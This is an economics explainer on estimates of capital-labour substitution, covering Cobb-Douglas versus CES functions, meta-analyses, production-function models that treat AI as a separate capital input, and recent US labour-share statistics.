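Results for firms don't carry over directly to a country, because firms that automate take sales from competitors. That is also why employment at automating firms can grow while automation reduces the demand for labour overall.

Perhaps the most useful evidence comes from investments that didn't change labour's share. US tax breaks for equipment between 2001 and 2011 led firms to invest more and hire more, and labour's share in those firms didn't fall. A Finnish programme that subsidised machinery had the same result. Restrepo's explanation is that neither policy took tasks away from workers, because the American firms bought more capital for tasks that machines already did and the Finnish firms bought machines to make new products. This fits the theory's central distinction between adding capital and expanding the range of tasks that capital can do.

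A French study is harder to explain. Firms that imported more automation equipment because foreign suppliers had improved also showed no change in labour's share. Restrepo points out that these firms were already customers of the same suppliers, so they were probably adding to automation they already had. The study itself emphasises that cheaper production let the firms expand and hire. Restrepo may be right, but if researchers classify an investment as automation only after seeing labour's share fall, no result could contradict the theory. In a fair test, researchers would record which tasks the new machines took over before looking at labour's share.

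## What estimates of capital-labour substitution show

Since the early 1960s, economists have published thousands of estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. The estimates range from below zero to above three, but most are below the value of one that Cobb-Douglas assumes. This is evidence against Cobb-Douglas as a description of the past, but it is weaker evidence about AI than it seems because of where the estimates come from.

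### Why the same data fit different elasticities

Estimating σ looks easy, because statistical agencies publish figures for wages, the cost of capital and capital per worker. But technology changes at the same time as prices. If A_K is the effectiveness of each machine and A_L that of each worker, the CES formula for income shares becomes

s_K/s_L is proportional to (w/r × A_K/A_L)^(σ−1)

Nobody observes the ratio A_K/A_L. Economists call technical change biased if it changes this ratio and neutral if it doesn't.

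Suppose that over some decades wages double relative to the cost of capital, capital per worker rises by a factor of 2.8, and labour's share falls from 60 to 51.5 percent. An economist who assumes neutral technical change will conclude that σ is 1.5. One who thinks workers have become four times as effective relative to machines will conclude that it is 0.5. One who believes that automation changes the exponents can keep σ at one and let α rise from 0.40 to 0.485. All three explanations fit the data perfectly, but they imply different outcomes if wages double again relative to the cost of capital and technical change is neutral.

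| σ | What happened to technology | Labour share after the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Technical change was neutral | 43% |
| 1 | Automation raised α | 51.5% |
| 0.5 | Workers became four times as effective relative to machines | 60% |

In 1978 the economists Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved that σ can't be determined from data on output, inputs and marginal products alone, because for any value of σ, some path of technology would have produced the same data. To estimate it, economists need either an assumption about technology or a change in prices unrelated to technology.

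### Estimates from one country over time

Most studies of national data make an assumption about technology. Raval (2019), in *What's Wrong with Capital in the Twenty-First Century's Model?*, shows how much the estimate of σ depends on that assumption by estimating it three times from the same data for US manufacturing between 1970 and 2010.

| Assumption about technical change | Estimated σ |
|---|---|
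| Neutral | 1.9 |
| Biased at a constant rate | 0.56 |
| Biased at a rate that changes over time | 0.69 |

The estimate of 1.9 is the most precise of the three, but only because assuming neutrality attributes the whole trend in income shares to prices. Allowing a constant rate of bias gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.05 to 1.07, which includes both Cobb-Douglas (an elasticity of 1) and nearly fixed proportions (an elasticity near 0).

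Some of the older support for Cobb-Douglas also came from assuming that technical change is neutral. Ernst Berndt made that assumption in 1976 and estimated a σ of one for the United States. Pol Antràs also got about one in 2004 when he assumed neutrality, but between 0.6 and 0.9 when he allowed for biased technical change.

Allowing for a trend in technology may also make the estimate too low for forecasts decades ahead. The remaining variation in the data is mostly short-run movement around the trend, and a firm won't rebuild a factory in response to one year of high interest rates.

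Some researchers estimate equations for the production function, the wage and the rental rate together, and require σ to be the same in all of them. Miguel León-Ledesma and colleagues tested this joint method on simulated economies with a known σ. It did better than a single equation, although recovering the right value was difficult either way. The joint method also can't fix poor data. Antràs estimated that US machines became 1.3 to 1.6 percent less effective each year after the Second World War, while a study using the joint method found an improvement of about 0.4 percent a year. Raval attributes most of the gap to the two studies' different price indexes for capital goods.

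### Estimates from differences between countries

The best-known estimate above one comes from *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman 2013; journal version 2014). The paper uses data on labour's share of corporate income in 59 countries, each with at least 15 years of figures between 1975 and 2012. Over that period labour's share fell by about 5 percentage points worldwide, and the price of investment goods, such as machinery and computers, fell by about 25 percent relative to consumer goods.

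Labour's share and the price of investment goods both fell, but that alone is weak evidence that one caused the other. Karabarbounis and Neiman therefore tested whether labour's share fell further in countries where investment goods became cheaper faster. Their regression removes any trend common to all countries. If the size of the price fall had made no difference, they would have estimated a σ of one. Their preferred estimate was 1.25, and their six baseline estimates ranged from 1.17 to 1.49. At 1.25, cheaper investment goods explain about half of the worldwide fall in labour's share.

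This design has the advantage of comparing changes over decades, so it should capture long-run substitution. But the result depends on which data are used. When Karabarbounis and Neiman used labour's share of the whole economy instead of the corporate sector, the relationship was no longer statistically significant, and they could not rule out a σ of one. They reasonably prefer corporate data because self-employed people's income mixes wages with returns on capital.

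If markups rose in the same countries where investment goods became cheaper, labour's share would fall there even under Cobb-Douglas. When Karabarbounis and Neiman accounted for markups, which they estimated from investment data, their average σ hardly changed, at 1.26. But for the combination of data behind their preferred estimate, σ fell from 1.25 to 1.03 or 1.11, depending on which investment figures they used, and neither value is statistically distinguishable from one.

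The identification problem also remains, because the method assumes that improvements in the effectiveness of capital were unrelated to the fall in its price. Karabarbounis and Neiman checked this by using countries' overall productivity growth as a stand-in for those improvements, and σ fell only to 1.20. Raval worries that capital prices may have fallen fastest where governments opened up to trade, since most countries import nearly all their capital goods. Trade can lower labour's share in ways other than making capital cheaper, for example by moving labour-intensive production abroad.

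Glover and Short (2019) dispute the estimate more directly. Karabarbounis and Neiman treat each country as moving from one long-run equilibrium to another, which lets them use the price of investment goods in place of the rental rate. Glover and Short base their method on the path between equilibria and estimate a σ near or below one.

Another international comparison suggests an elasticity below one. Trammell and Patel cite evidence that, among countries using the most advanced technology of their time, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares.

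### Estimates built up from factories

In *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, Oberfield and Raval (2021) compare factories in the same year to avoid assumptions about how technology changes over time. Wage differences between parts of the United States last for decades, while a machine costs about the same everywhere. If σ is 0.4, a factory in an area with 10 percent higher wages will use about 4 percent more capital per worker, so it will spend about 6 percent less on capital relative to labour.

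Using censuses of more than 180,000 factories, they estimate elasticities between 0.3 and 0.5 for a typical factory. Wages might be high in some places because the local factories use unusual technology, which would distort these estimates. So they also made estimates using only wage differences with other causes, such as a pleasant climate, which leads people to accept lower pay, or growth in other local industries, which raises the wages factories must offer. These estimates ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6.

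A whole industry can substitute more easily than any factory in it. When wages rise, labour-intensive factories have to raise their prices most, and they lose customers to factories that rely more on machines. In the simplest version of Oberfield and Raval's model,

σ_industry = (1−χ) × σ_factory + χ × ε

Here ε is how strongly customers respond to price differences between factories, and χ is how much factories differ in their use of capital, from zero if they are all alike to one if some use only machines and the rest use only people. In US industries χ averages about 0.1. With a σ of 0.4 in each factory and an ε of 2.9, the average after an adjustment for materials, the industry's σ is 0.65. The full calculation gives a σ between 0.5 and 0.7 for US manufacturing as a whole.

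Houthakker showed that rigid plants can add up to a Cobb-Douglas economy if they are distributed in a particular way. Oberfield and Raval tested this idea by measuring how plants actually differ. In the example above, χ would have to be 0.24 for the industry's σ to reach one. For χ to reach even 0.2, the ratio of capital costs to labour costs would have to vary more than three times as widely between factories as it does.

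The mechanism exists in the United States but is too weak there to produce Cobb-Douglas. It is stronger in India, where factories differ much more. Raval reports that applying the American values for factories and customers to India's mix of factories gives a σ of 1.1. In the United States, changes in the mix of factories lowered σ slightly, from 0.60 in 1972 to 0.54 in 2007. So an economy's σ isn't fixed by its technology and can change as firms become more or less alike.

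These figures leave out services, which make up most of the US economy. Some evidence suggests that this doesn't matter much. Using national time series, Berthold Herrendorf and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.80 for manufacturing and 0.84 for the whole economy.

### Averaging thousands of estimates

Because results conflict, some economists have turned to meta-analysis, which combines estimates from many studies and examines why they differ. In *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020) collected 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. They put the long-run σ for the US economy between 0.45 and 0.87 and reject Cobb-Douglas throughout.

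In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021) collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution from 121 studies of more than 100 countries. The 2019 version of the paper was titled *Death to the Cobb-Douglas Production Function*. The estimates average 0.9 if each study counts equally, which would be close enough to 1 to make Cobb-Douglas a decent approximation. They argue that publication bias makes this average misleading.

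A negative σ makes little sense, so a researcher who gets one will probably look for a mistake or try another method. A result that is too high by the same amount looks plausible and goes into the paper. Each researcher may be acting sensibly, but the published average ends up too high, and the least precise studies push it up most because their errors are largest. Gechert and colleagues found that pattern, which they summarise with a regression line:

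expected estimate = 0.49 + 0.88 × standard error

The standard error measures how imprecise an estimate is. Estimates with a standard error of 0.1 average about 0.58, and those with a standard error of 0.5 average about 0.93. If researchers reported all their estimates, the average would not depend on precision. Extending this trend to a standard error of zero gives an elasticity of about 0.5, and several more elaborate corrections give between 0.4 and 0.55.

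The published results also cluster just past the usual threshold for statistical significance. Within a narrow band around the threshold, 30 estimates are just significant and 9 just miss. Gechert and colleagues report a similar preference for results that are just consistent with Cobb-Douglas, but that finding rests on at most 12 estimates, so it is weak evidence that economists have been selecting results to defend the function.

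Imprecise studies might also get higher values for a legitimate reason, such as a method that is both noisier and more accurate. Gechert and colleagues tried to rule this out by using only the part of each study's imprecision that comes from its sample size. The corrected average fell to about 0.3, so publication bias still looks like the better explanation.

Their preferred figure for σ is also 0.3, with an upper limit of 0.6, but they reach it by giving more weight to studies that compare industries rather than countries, and to studies that use the cost of capital rather than wages alone. Estimates based on the cost of capital average 0.4, and those based on wages average about 0.8.

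The correction of the estimated elasticity from 0.9 to 0.5 is convincing. The further correction to 0.3 is less convincing, because the cost of capital is hard to measure, and random errors in measuring a price make buyers seem less responsive to it than they are. For a national economy, 0.3 is probably too low.

The two meta-analyses also disagree about the identification problem. Knoblach and colleagues attribute most of the differences between studies to how researchers model technical change. Gechert and colleagues find that assumptions about technical change have little systematic effect, even though changing them in Raval's example moved σ from 1.9 to 0.56. In either case, averaging the estimates can't remove an error that most of the studies share.

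### Long-run substitution and depreciation

The evidence partly supports the claim by defenders of Cobb-Douglas that σ approaches one when firms have enough time. Estimates are higher in the long run than in the short run, but they remain below one. Oberfield and Raval followed individual factories over time and estimated σ at 0.21 in the short run and 0.34 in the long run. Robert Chirinko and Debdulal Mallick used slow movements in the cost of capital across US industries and also found much more substitution in the long run, with long-run estimates ranging from 0.40 to 0.65.

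These studies may miss the slowest response, invention. If higher wages lead engineers to design machines that save labour, factories in low-wage areas get those machines too, so a comparison between areas won't show the effect. Oberfield and Raval model this response and find that if σ is below one without invention, including invention raises it, but not above one. An estimate of 0.6 could therefore become 0.8 over several decades, but not 1.2. In their model, invention reduces the gain in labour's share from cheaper capital but doesn't turn it into a loss.

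Whether σ is above or below one can also depend on how depreciation is treated. Rognlie showed that the net elasticity is lower than the gross one when capital accumulates and its return falls. But Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014), in *Capital Depreciation and Labor Shares Around the World*, point out that the reason for the accumulation matters. Suppose a machine costs 100 dollars, depreciates by 10 percent a year and has to earn a net return of 5 percent, so using it costs 15 dollars a year.

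| | Yearly cost of using the machine | Return after depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| Before | $15 | $5 |
| Required return falls to 3% | $13 (down 13%) | $3 (down 40%) |
| Price of the machine falls to $75 | $11.25 (down 25%) | $3.75 (down 25%) |

When the required return falls, the net return falls by a much larger percentage than the gross cost, so σ can be above one in gross terms and below one in net terms. When machines become cheaper, both fall by the same percentage, so the two elasticities are always on the same side of one. Cheaper AI hardware is closer to the second case, at least once its price has settled. If σ is below one in gross terms, cheaper hardware should therefore raise labour's share of both gross and net income.

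On this evidence, a σ between 0.5 and 0.9 seems most reasonable for a rich economy over a decade or more, with values near the top of that range more plausible over longer periods. The Cobb-Douglas value of 1 is just outside the range, and the cross-country estimate of 1.25 is possible but poorly supported.

### Applying the estimates to AI

A range of 0.5 to 0.9 is narrow enough to be useful for the price changes economists have studied, but not for the much larger ones people expect from AI. The table starts from a labour share of 60 percent and applies the CES formula to a fall in the price of all capital relative to labour, with neutral technical change.

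| σ | Capital becomes 25% cheaper | Capital becomes 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 94% |
| 0.7 | 62% | 86% |
| 0.9 | 61% | 70% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 1.25 | 58% | 32% |

A 25 percent fall is about what Karabarbounis and Neiman observed over more than three decades. For a change of that size, the values from 0.5 to 1.25 give labour shares within 5 percentage points of one another, which helps explain why the debate has been so hard to settle. For a hundredfold fall, they differ by more than 60 points. (The price of AI could fall that far without the price of all capital doing so, since buildings and vehicles won't become a hundred times cheaper because chips do.)

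The last column also assumes that σ stays constant throughout, which nothing in the data supports. Oberfield and Raval describe their figure as a first-order summary of how firms would respond to a change in prices, starting from existing factories. They don't assume that the economy follows a CES function, and their formula implies that σ will change if factories begin to differ more in their use of machines.

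The error could go in either direction. Trammell and Patel suggest that the first doubling of the capital stock might lower the return on capital only slightly, because workers could make good use of more machines of known types. Each further doubling would lower it by more than half, because workers would already have those machines. In that case, σ would be above one for small changes and below one for large ones.

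Trammell and Korinek's robot example implies the reverse. While robots are too expensive to be worth building, the economy is exactly Cobb-Douglas, and an economist with perfect data would estimate a σ of one. In the earlier example, the price of a robot could fall from a million dollars to half a million without changing that estimate. But soon afterwards firms would start building robots, and people and capital would become perfect substitutes at the margin.

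How far the existing estimates apply to AI therefore depends on what AI does. If it mainly lowers the price of equipment people already use, a σ below one is the best guess, and labour's share should rise a little. If it lets machines do work that only people could do before, the factories and countries in these studies are a poor guide, because none of them could get such machines at any price.

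## Whether AI can be treated as one more kind of capital

Nearly all estimates of σ come from firms that had no AI to buy. Some economists have responded by adding AI to the production function as a separate input, alongside labour and ordinary capital, with its own elasticity of substitution. AI then has a quantity, a price and a rental rate like any other capital good, and its effect on labour's share depends on numbers that economists can try to estimate. This approach works best if AI resembles earlier capital goods, which mostly became cheaper and more plentiful while doing much the same things.

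### Production functions with two layers

Many of these models use a nested production function, in which one function sits inside another. The version in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* is

Y = K^α G^(1−α), where G = (L^ρ + (B × K_AI)^ρ)^(1/ρ) and ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here K is physical capital, K_AI is AI capital, and B is the productivity of AI capital. G is a composite of labour and AI, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI only.

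The outer Cobb-Douglas layer fixes physical capital's share of income at α, and the inner CES layer divides the rest between labour and AI. Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026) use the same structure in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* to study imported AI in Latin America. They chose it because it lets AI either replace or complement workers without changing physical capital's long-run share.

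In the baseline of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, physical capital receives 33 percent of income, AI capital 14 percent and labour 53 percent. If σ is 2, doubling the amount of AI capital raises AI's share to 18 percent and lowers labour's to 49 percent. If σ is 0.5, the same doubling lowers AI's share to 8 percent and raises labour's to 59 percent. Physical capital's share stays at 33 percent in both cases.

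A function with a single layer spreads the change in shares across both labour and ordinary capital. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) puts ordinary capital, labour and AI capital (chips, data centres and model weights) into one CES function, with the same elasticity between every pair. Starting from the same shares, with an elasticity of 2, doubling AI capital lowers labour's share only to 50 percent, because ordinary capital's share also falls, from 33 to 31 percent. But a single elasticity can't express the idea that AI replaces office workers more easily than it replaces office buildings.

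The effect on labour's share also depends on where the AI comes from. Montes-Rojas and colleagues treat AI as an input that firms buy from abroad, so payments for it are not part of the country's income. In the nested example with σ at 2, labour's share of that income would fall from 62 to 60 percent, about half the drop in a country that owns its AI.

### Why wages and the labour share turn at different points

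The average wage equals labour's share times output per worker, so the percentage change in the wage is roughly the sum of the percentage changes in those two. The table applies the formulas in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* to a 10 percent increase in AI capital, with physical capital and hours of work fixed.

| σ between labour and AI | Output per worker | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
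| 0.5 | +1.38% | +2.06% | +3.44% |
| 1 | +1.38% | 0 | +1.38% |
| 2 | +1.38% | −1.03% | +0.35% |
| 3.03 | +1.38% | −1.38% | 0 |
| 5 | +1.38% | −1.65% | −0.27% |

(The changes in the labour share are percentages of the share itself, so −1.03% takes it from 53.2 to about 52.7 percent of income.)

Cheaper AI therefore lowers labour's share when σ exceeds 1, but lowers the wage only when σ exceeds 1/α, which is about 3 in this calibration. Montes-Rojas and colleagues write that cheaper AI reduces the demand for formal workers as soon as σ exceeds 1. But they use the same production function, so with physical capital fixed, cheaper AI reduces the demand for labour at a given wage only when σ exceeds 1/α.

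Both thresholds depend on the outer layer being Cobb-Douglas, which sets the elasticity between physical capital and the labour-AI composite at one. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* also covers the case where this elasticity takes another value, σ_o. The wage then falls when σ is above σ_o divided by physical capital's share of income. If σ_o is 0.6, a reasonable value given the estimates for ordinary capital, the wage threshold drops from 3.03 to 1.8.

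The threshold for the labour share also changes. More AI makes the labour-AI composite plentiful relative to buildings and ordinary machines. If σ_o is below one, the composite loses income share to them, and labour bears part of that loss. Labour's share can therefore fall even when σ, the elasticity between labour and AI, is slightly below one. With σ_o at 0.6, the paper's formula implies that more AI lowers labour's share whenever σ is above about 0.82.

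The wage threshold of 3 also applies only if physical capital stays fixed. If investors supply more of it at a constant rental rate, 10 percent more AI raises the wage by about 1 percent when σ is 2 and by 0.4 percent when σ is 5. In that case the wage rises at any finite σ, although labour's share still falls when σ is above one. The threshold therefore matters most in the first few years of an AI boom, before investment in physical capital has caught up.

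The baseline σ of 2 is an assumption. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* defends it as cautious because most estimates for ordinary capital are lower, and lower values make a fall in wages less likely. But at those lower values, more AI would raise labour's share instead of lowering it. The paper says there is good empirical support for σ being above one, but of the three estimates it cites for capital and labour, only Karabarbounis and Neiman's is above one.

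### Measuring the price and quantity of AI capital

To estimate σ for AI, economists need to know how much AI capital there is and what it costs. National accounts have no separate entry for AI capital. Chips appear under computing equipment, some software and research count as investment, and much of the rest appears as ordinary business expenses.

Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, built a price index from about 50 AI chips released between 2013 and 2024. Because a new chip may cost more than an old one but do many times the work, they used a hedonic regression, which estimates how a chip's price varies with its speed, memory and power consumption, and attributes the remaining differences to the year of release. With 2019 set to 1, the index fell from 10.7 in 2013 to 0.34 in 2024, a drop of 97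 percent, or 27 percent a year. The comparable price of information technology fell by 77 percent during the computer boom from 1990 to 2001.

They then estimated the stock of AI capital by adding up investment year by year, adjusting for chip prices and subtracting depreciation of 15.6 percent a year. The stock grew from 15 billion dollars in 2018 to 625 billion in 2024, in 2019 prices. That is still less than 5 percent of the value of US buildings and other structures.

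The price index is more reliable than the estimate of the stock. The investment figures record money flowing into AI companies, including mergers and acquisitions. An acquisition changes who owns a company but doesn't create new capital. The figures also appear to leave out data centres that established technology companies pay for from their own profits.

Most firms pay for access to an AI model rather than buying AI chips, so Bontadini and colleagues measured the price of that access, using 19 model releases from leading developers between March 2023 and March 2026. Prices per token (a chunk of text, about three-quarters of a word) fell by 24.5 percent a year. Adjusted for the models' growing capability, they fell by 38.5 percent a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 14 to 56 percent.

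The direction is clear, but the capability adjustment is crude. Bontadini and colleagues divided each price by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. This treats a model that scores 150 as delivering exactly 1.5 times as much as one that scores 100, but the index isn't scaled that way.

### Cloud services and the labour share

An industry's measured labour share also depends on whether it buys AI as a service or owns it. Suppose a retailer has 100 million dollars left after paying its other suppliers, and spends 54 million on wages and 10 million on AI from a cloud company. National accounts subtract the cloud bill when calculating value added, so the retailer's value added is 90 million and its labour share is 60 percent. If the retailer had owned the same AI and earned the 10 million on it, its value added would have been 100 million and its labour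 share 54 percent.

The 10 million still appears in the accounts as the cloud company's income. The two errors roughly cancel for the whole economy, so the national labour share is about right. But researchers who compare industries will underestimate the use of AI capital in retail and overestimate it in the technology sector.

The 2025 revision of the international accounting rules treats some long-term contracts for dedicated cloud hardware as investment by the customer. But as Bontadini and colleagues point out, it doesn't cover ordinary pay-per-use access, which is how most firms get their AI.

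### An estimate for AI and skilled labour

Luduvice and Pinheiro used their price index to help estimate an elasticity for AI capital. Their production function has more layers than the earlier one. Skilled workers, meaning those with a college degree, work with equipment, and AI capital works with the two together. The combination of all three can replace unskilled labour. Buildings enter through a Cobb-Douglas outer layer.

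The paper estimates seven parameters with the generalised method of moments (GMM), which looks for the values that bring a set of theoretical conditions closest to holding on average in the data. One condition is that AI capital and buildings earn the same return, because otherwise investors would move their money. The paper uses 22 conditions and US data from 1963 to 2024. The AI-specific conditions apply only from 2013.

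| Pair of inputs | Estimated elasticity |
|---|---|
| Skilled labour and equipment | 0.24 |
| AI capital and the bundle of skilled labour and equipment | 0.89 |
| The combination of all three and unskilled labour | 2.7 |

The 0.89 is the elasticity between AI and a bundle that is about one-third equipment by cost, not between AI and labour. Unskilled workers are outside the bundle, and the elasticity of 2.7 makes them gross substitutes for the combination that contains AI. The model also includes no direct interaction between AI and unskilled workers, so it can't represent a chatbot that helps a warehouse worker or replaces a call-centre worker without a degree.

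The estimate is also not really about AI, because Luduvice and Pinheiro's own AI series is so short that they used official data on computers and peripherals instead. That category includes AI chips and servers, but also office laptops and printers, and it excludes software and trained models. When they started the AI conditions in 1995, 2000 or 2005 instead of 2013, the estimate stayed between 0.89 and 0.92. This is a sign of robustness, as they say, but it also suggests that the estimate applies to computers in general.

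The estimate also doesn't give strong evidence against Cobb-Douglas. Re-estimating the model on 500 resampled versions of the data gives a 95 percent interval of 0.76 to 0.95. But the program excludes values between about 0.95 and 1.05, because the calculations become unstable near one, so the top of the interval is the edge of the excluded range. The searches on the resampled data also started below one. In the original data, lifting the exclusion gives the same estimate, and values above one fit noticeably worse, so an elasticity somewhat below one is still the best reading.

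An elasticity of 0.89 is close to the Cobb-Douglas value of 1. If the price of AI halves relative to the bundle, spending on AI falls by only about 7 percent relative to spending on the bundle.

### Cheaper AI and a larger role for AI

The AI weight in the production function is 2.4 percent, which is AI's share of the income that goes to AI, equipment and skilled labour together. AI capital receives 1.3 percent of all output. Luduvice and Pinheiro used the model to compare two permanent changes, a halving of the price of AI capital and a doubling of the AI weight. They interpret the doubling either as AI performing more tasks or as chief executives pushing for wider use.

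The paper doesn't report the resulting labour shares, but its parameters and results imply the figures in the last column if hours of work don't change.

| | AI capital | Output | Skilled wage relative to unskilled | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 1.82 | 68.4% |
| Price of AI halves | +89% | +1.0% | 1.85 | 68.5% |
| AI weight doubles | +81% | −1.9% | 1.73 | 67.5% |
| Both | +245% | 0.0% | 1.78 | 67.7% |

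Halving the price of AI capital and doubling its weight increase AI capital by similar amounts, but they move labour's share in opposite directions. Halving the price raises skilled workers' share of income by about 0.3 percentage points and lowers unskilled workers' share by about 0.2, so labour's total share hardly changes. Doubling the weight lowers skilled workers' share by about 1.4 points and raises unskilled workers' share by less than a third of that. All these changes are small because AI starts with so little of the economy, and a forecast in which AI capital receives 20 percent of output would need much larger ones.

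The fall in output when the weight doubles is less convincing. Luduvice and Pinheiro explain it as the result of making the economy rely more on an input it has very little of. In a CES function, shifting weight to an input lowers output if there is less of that input than of the others, measured in the model's units. The size of the 1.9 percent loss, and possibly whether output falls at all, therefore depends on how the model scales AI capital.

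Doubling the weight also misrepresents voluntary automation, because it can reduce output. In the task models, a firm gives a task to a machine only if that lowers its costs, so making machines capable of more tasks can't reduce what an efficient economy produces. Doubling the weight is closer to a company's managers forcing everyone to use AI than to AI learning to do new work.

### Elasticities from twelve countries

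Bontadini and colleagues estimated substitution between labour and several kinds of capital in nine industries across the United States and eleven European countries. They averaged the yearly changes in prices and cost shares within each of two periods, 1998–2007 and 2011–2019, and pooled these averages to estimate the elasticities. When they combined all capital into one input, they estimated an elasticity of 0.54 between capital and labour, in line with most other estimates.

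With more than two inputs, the usual elasticity does not show which shares rise. If computing becomes cheaper, a firm may also change how much it spends on buildings or research, and those changes affect how many people it employs. Bontadini and colleagues therefore used the Morishima elasticity. For computing and labour, it is the percentage by which firms raise the amount of computing they use relative to labour when computing becomes one percent cheaper, other prices stay the same and firms have adjusted all their inputs. If it is below one, a fall in the price of computing reduces spending on computing relative to spending on labour.

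Unlike the ordinary σ, the Morishima elasticity depends on which price changes.

| Kind of capital | Capital becomes 1% cheaper | Wages rise by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Digital (software, computers, communications equipment) | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Other equipment and buildings | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Intangibles other than software, such as research and organisation | 0.75 | 0.55 |

The numbers are the percentage increases in capital relative to labour. All are below one. The elasticities between the different kinds of capital are also below one, and the highest is 0.89. On these estimates, a 10 percent fall in the price of digital capital lowers digital capital's share of costs by somewhat less than 0.2 percentage points and raises labour's share by about the same amount.

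Bontadini and colleagues then simulated 40 years of falling prices. When prices kept changing as they did in 2011–2019, with digital capital becoming only 0.6 percent cheaper a year, labour's share declined slightly because the estimated trend in technology lowers it. When digital capital became 10 percent cheaper a year, its share of costs reached zero within 30 years and labour's share rose. Labour's share rose further when digital capital became 20 percent cheaper a year and other intangibles 10 percent cheaper.

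Digital capital's cost share can't be zero while firms still pay for computers. The zero comes from the equations, in which each 10 percent price cut removes the same number of percentage points from the share, however small it has become. With a constant elasticity of 0.59, the share would instead fall from about 4 percent to a little over 1 percent after 30 years, and labour would gain less. In the simulations, digital prices also fall more than ten times as fast as they did on average in 2011–2019, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

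### What could push the elasticity above one

Bontadini and colleagues give several reasons why the future could differ from their simulations. Their data end in 2019, so the digital capital they cover is mostly databases, office software and servers. Few firms could buy a system that writes reports or answers customers' questions at the time.

Cloud spending biases the estimated elasticity downward. Suppose computing becomes cheaper and a retailer cuts its yearly spending on its own servers from 5 million dollars to 4 million, but starts paying 3 million for cloud services. Its total spending on computing rises from 5 to 7 million, which implies an elasticity above one, but the accounts show capital costs falling from 5 to 4 million, which implies an elasticity below one. The study also leaves out the information and communication industry, where much of the offsetting cloud income appears,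 so that income can't correct the bias. The size of the bias before 2020 is unknown, but it has probably grown since then as cloud use has increased.

Firms also need time to retrain people and redesign their procedures around a new technology. Until they have done so, they will respond less to cheaper AI than they eventually would, and estimates from that period will be too low. Averaging over several years reduces this problem but doesn't remove it if reorganisation takes decades.

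The most serious caveat is that AI may change how firms combine tasks. An elasticity describes how firms respond to prices while the way they organise work stays the same. Bontadini and colleagues use Amazon as an example of a company that reorganised retail rather than buying cheaper equipment for existing shops. If AI takes over tasks that used to need human judgement, including coordinating other tasks, they think the elasticities could rise above one and labour's share could fall. If it mainly makes research, software and other intangibles cheaper to produce, and people still have to work with them, their simulations should at least have the right direction.

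Recent US data fit a growing role for digital capital better than a fall in its price alone. With an elasticity below one, digital capital should lose income share as it gets cheaper, but Bontadini and colleagues show that software capital's share has risen sharply since 2017. Most of the increase is within the software industry, where it may partly reflect market power. In other industries, the rise in digital capital's share is modest, although it is clearly larger when they count cloud payments as a return on capital. They couldn't separate AI from other cloud services, so the rise may still come mostly from ordinary computing.

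## Whether the falling labour share refutes Cobb-Douglas

Workers in the United States receive a smaller fraction of income than at any time since the main official series began in 1947. This fall does not necessarily refute Cobb-Douglas, in which σ is one, because the function implies a constant labour share only if its exponents are fixed and the degree of competition does not change. Most explanations of the fall do not require σ to differ from one.

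### The official figures

The most quoted series appears in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), a quarterly release that covers businesses outside farming. It put labour's share at a record low of 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Dividing the release's index of labour cost per unit of output by its price index gives the share in other recent periods.

| Period | Labour share |
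|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1960 | 66.2% |
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| Average of 2017 | 56.5% |
| First quarter of 2024 | 54.7% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 53.9% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 53.0% |

The 1960 figure is the highest in the series, which *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts from 1947. The 2000 figure comes from *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026), which takes it from a 2017 publication, so later revisions may have changed it slightly.

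Revisions also affect the recent quarters. The first estimate for early 2026 was 54.1 percent, as Indeed Hiring Lab reported, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered it to 53.7 in June. For the second quarter, the Bureau published 52.9 percent in August and lowered it to 52.8 in September. The annual update of the national accounts then raised the estimates of pay, and the indexes now imply about 54.0 and 53.4 percent for the two quarters. This is why 53.0 percent can be a record low even though the Bureau had already published lower figures.

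The 53.0 percent will probably change too. It uses data from October, when the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put annualised growth at 3.4 percent. The bureau's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised that to 4.3 percent. If the estimate of pay stays the same, the higher output would lower labour's share by about 0.1 percentage points in the next release, due on 8 December.

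A second official measure divides employees' pay and benefits by gross domestic income, all the income earned from producing the country's output. Employees are on track to receive less than half of that income in 2026, which would be the only such year since 1929, according to Commerce Department figures reported in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

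This measure is lower mainly because it treats self-employed people and housing differently. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that self-employed people earn the same hourly pay as employees and counts that amount as labour income. The second measure counts none of their income as pay but includes all of it in total income. It also includes homeowners' imputed rent, nearly all of which is capital income. Including government, which the Bureau leaves out, raises the second measure, because the accounts record no government income beyond employees' pay and depreciation.

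In *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, Karabarbounis (2023) sets out the US accounts for 2019, when employees received 11.4 trillion dollars. The labour share this implies varies widely with what counts as income.

| Employees' pay divided by | Labour share in 2019 |
|---|---|
| GDP | 53% |
| GDP without production taxes and self-employed people's income | 62% |
| The same, without depreciation | 76% |

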